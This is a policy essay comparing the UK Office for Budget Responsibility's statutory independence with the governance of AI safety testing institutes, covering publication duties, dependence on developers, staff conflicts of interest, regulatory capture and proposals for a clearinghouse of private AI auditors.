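The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has "complete discretion" over how it does its main job, provided that it is objective, transparent and impartial. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 Explanatory Notes* confirm that it can use any methods it considers appropriate. It also decides the content of its publications and its research program. But it may consider only the government's policies, so it cannot assess the effects of an opposition party's plans.

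The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) must produce forecasts twice each financial year and report once a year on how accurate its earlier forecasts were. Every report must explain its main assumptions and risks. The OBR can demand any government information it reasonably needs for this work, along with an explanation from the officials who hold it. Since 2024, the government has also had to publish an OBR assessment alongside any major tax or spending measure, with some exceptions.

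The non-executive members of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) must appoint an outside expert to review its reports at least once every five years. The OBR must publish each review and send it to Parliament. *External review of the Office for Budget Responsibility* (Page, 2014) was the first of these statutory reviews.

HM Treasury describes the OBR as a body corporate, which means it has its own legal personality, but its staff are civil servants and it acts on behalf of the Crown. The act also lets the Treasury decide how much funding the OBR gets and on what conditions. The OBR's legal independence has therefore worked alongside close ties to government and without guaranteed funding.

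The act has not ended political pressure. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned in December 2025 after outsiders accessed one of its reports before release. According to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), the Treasury then took more than six months to nominate a successor. The committee approved Jonathan Haskel in July 2026. The act lets MPs veto a candidate but gives them no way to make the Treasury nominate one quickly.

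Politicians have also blamed the OBR for limits on public spending. The Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) rejected calls to fundamentally change the OBR's independence and argued that many of them came from a desire to spend more. The OBR kept its role, which suggests that a statute and a committee with a stake in the matter can help a body survive hostility.

### What would carry over to AI testing

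The rules on appointments could carry over almost unchanged. A Commons committee could hold a veto over the UK institute's director, and the Treasury Committee noted that the reasoning behind its veto might apply to other independent bodies. The institute's discretion over its methods would be just as easy to write into law. Neither change would require the institute to leave the Cabinet Office, although MPs might reasonably ask why the director should be protected if the prime minister could still reorganize the unit.

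Publishing findings would be harder for an AI institute than for the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). An AI institute's findings can be dangerous, for example if they help someone attack a hospital, and the OBR's figures don't carry that risk. The OBR also publishes on a schedule that the government can plan for, whereas AI developers release models at short notice.

Suppose an act required the institute to report within 30 days of the release of any frontier model it had tested. If the institute found a new model could help someone shut down a water system, it would publish the model's name, the risks tested and a severity grade. The method would go into a secret annex for ministers and for Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material. A minister could remove a passage from the public version only by giving the committee a written reason.

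The intelligence agencies would probably want the final say over their own secrets, and they would have a good case. The procedure would still be an improvement, because someone outside the government would know that a minister had removed something.

The OBR's right to information would carry over least well, because it applies to the government, whereas the UK institute mainly needs information from companies. Parliament could let the institute demand it, but without that power, a strict duty to publish might lead developers to refuse access. Applying the same publication terms to every company would at least prevent a large developer from bargaining for gentler treatment.

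A leak would also do more damage at an AI safety institute than at the OBR, whose chair resigned after outsiders saw a report early. If outsiders obtained an unreleased model or a company's trade secrets through the institute, developers could stop cooperating.

The most useful rule to copy may be the one requiring the government to publish an OBR assessment with its major measures. A similar law could require a government that restricts a frontier model to publish its institute's assessment, with dangerous details removed. The public would then know whether the testers' findings supported the decision, which is still unclear for the American export controls on Anthropic.

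### Dependence on companies and movement of staff

These protections against ministers would not stop a developer from withdrawing access. The UK institute's dealings with Anthropic show how valuable a company's goodwill is and how fast it can fade. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The New York Times, and it released findings six days after the model was announced. By September it had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model for the first time.

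An institute that relies on developers for early access to their models has a reason to avoid offending them. It could reduce this dependence by doing more work that doesn't need early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest research on ways to verify companies' claims about AI, and support for British testing firms that want government contracts. Being refused access would then be less damaging, but an institute that helped those firms grow might become reluctant to criticize their work.

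Hiring also links institutes to industry. The UK institute recruits from technology companies, universities and intelligence agencies. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment, is head of AI safety at the US center, according to Transformer. Recruits from industry know how developers build and test models, which outsiders would take years to learn, but they may also have friends, shares or future job prospects at the companies they examine.

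Shares are the easiest of these conflicts of interest to deal with. Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The New York Times puts the company's value at about $4 billion in early 2023 and suggests it could soon reach $900 billion, so selling probably cost him a great deal.

Pressure from the prospect of future jobs is harder to prevent. Apart from senior leaders, the institute's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some call their time there a "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to leave. A tester who hopes to work for a developer might soften a report even if the company never asks. Requiring testers to wait before joining a company whose models they had tested would reduce the temptation, but it could also deter the people the institute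 most needs. A lighter rule would take testers off a company's models once they began discussing a job there.

Companies can also influence findings through consent rules. A developer has a fair claim to keep its trade secrets out of a report, but a consent rule that also covers scores or conclusions lets the developer control the result. The American bill H.R. 9363 doesn't clearly separate the two. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which allows narrow redactions but no veto, comes closer to a reasonable balance.

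### How strong the case for regulatory capture is

Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. Most AI safety institutes have no rules to relax or fines to waive, so capture would be less obvious. An institute might make its tests easier, soften the wording of its reports or say nothing about problems it finds.

The UK institute depends on developers and recruits their former staff, which is strong evidence that companies have opportunities to influence it. Araujo and colleagues describe the early institutes' relations with industry as "productively close" but acknowledge that these relations might affect the institutes' impartiality.

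Evidence that capture has happened is much weaker. The New York Times reports that the UK institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and companies' own reports describe some of them. These findings count against capture, but not decisively. A developer can welcome the discovery of a flaw that it fixes before launch, because the fix improves the product. It would be a harder test of the institute's independence if a company refused to fix a dangerous flaw before a profitable release. Outsiders also cannot check the findings that the institute keeps private.

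The institutes' defenders reply that useful testing requires close contact with companies. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, notes that the institutes need good relationships with companies to get access to models at all. Good relationships may also help get flaws fixed. The UK institute's red team, led by Xander Davies, got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, told the company how, and heard back about the repairs. A tester whom OpenAI distrusted could have found the same flaw but might have struggled to get that response.

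This is a good argument for letting engineers talk to each other, but it does not justify letting a company delay a report indefinitely or hire a tester in the middle of an evaluation. An institute can have close technical contact with companies and still publish its contracts, register its staff's interests and keep publication decisions away from the people who negotiate access.

### A clearinghouse for private evaluators

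Another approach is to rely less on government testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits of AI companies. Companies that chose to take part would fund the system through fees.

In their proposal, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that independent federal agencies have become less able to provide neutral technical oversight because of the Slaughter ruling and *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision that reduced the weight courts give to agencies' interpretations of the law. They therefore want private auditors to do the evaluations and the government to supervise the auditors.

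Having the clearinghouse assign auditors is the strongest part of the plan. When a developer chooses its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it in order to win the next contract. Under the plan, an auditor would not lose a client over a harsh report. In American financial audits, by contrast, companies still select their own accountants.

The plan protects findings better from companies than from the government. After the Slaughter ruling, a president could probably dismiss the clearinghouse's leaders, who would control accreditation and assignments. An administration could then exclude an auditor it disliked without changing any reports. This is a realistic worry. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that people have already attacked some outside evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety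 research.

Fees also have a weakness if participation is voluntary, because a company that receives a bad audit can leave and stop paying. Making membership a condition of government contracts would discourage companies from leaving, and making it a legal requirement would prevent it.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would instead have an independent nonprofit run a shared fund, with advice from industry and civil society. A president could not dismiss the nonprofit's leaders. But the nonprofit would depend more on the companies' willingness to pay and have no official authority to exclude a bad auditor.

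Either design could fail if the audits were poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A company might use an official-looking audit of minor risks to deflect questions about serious ones. The organization's companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, adds that it is still very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what they are supposed to.

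Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are converging on the idea of outside checks, though Fathom campaigns for such checks. The companies' support would make voluntary fees more workable, but it also gives Congress a reason to check who writes the accreditation standards.

A clearinghouse would work best alongside a government institute. Private auditors could examine how companies manage risk, and government staff with security clearances could test for dangers that involve classified knowledge. If the two disagreed about a model, a government would find it harder to suppress the more worrying result.

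### Whether independence makes findings more credible

In its reply to MPs on the bill that created the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK Government agreed that the office had to be independent, and be seen as independent, for its forecasts to be believable. This is plausible, but it was a prediction rather than a measured effect.

The record of the AI institutes offers only indirect and mixed evidence. Security experts widely cited the UK institute's findings on Mythos, and the prime minister acted on its directors' warning in November, although the institute has no legal independence. Developers have told researchers that they value a tester's skill. Anthropic gave METR deep access, which could reflect either METR's skill or its independence from government.

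Legislators seem to care more about independence. Members of Congress objected when officials stopped the US center from publishing, and the Treasury Committee's defence of the OBR suggests that MPs value a source of figures that ministers do not control. But these views on how public bodies should work do not show that a legislator would believe a particular test result more if it came from a more independent institute.

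Independence does not guarantee trust, since critics have attacked both the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility and private AI evaluators. Researchers could measure how independence affects trust by showing people the same test result but attributing it variously to a ministry, a statutory body, a private evaluator or the developer.
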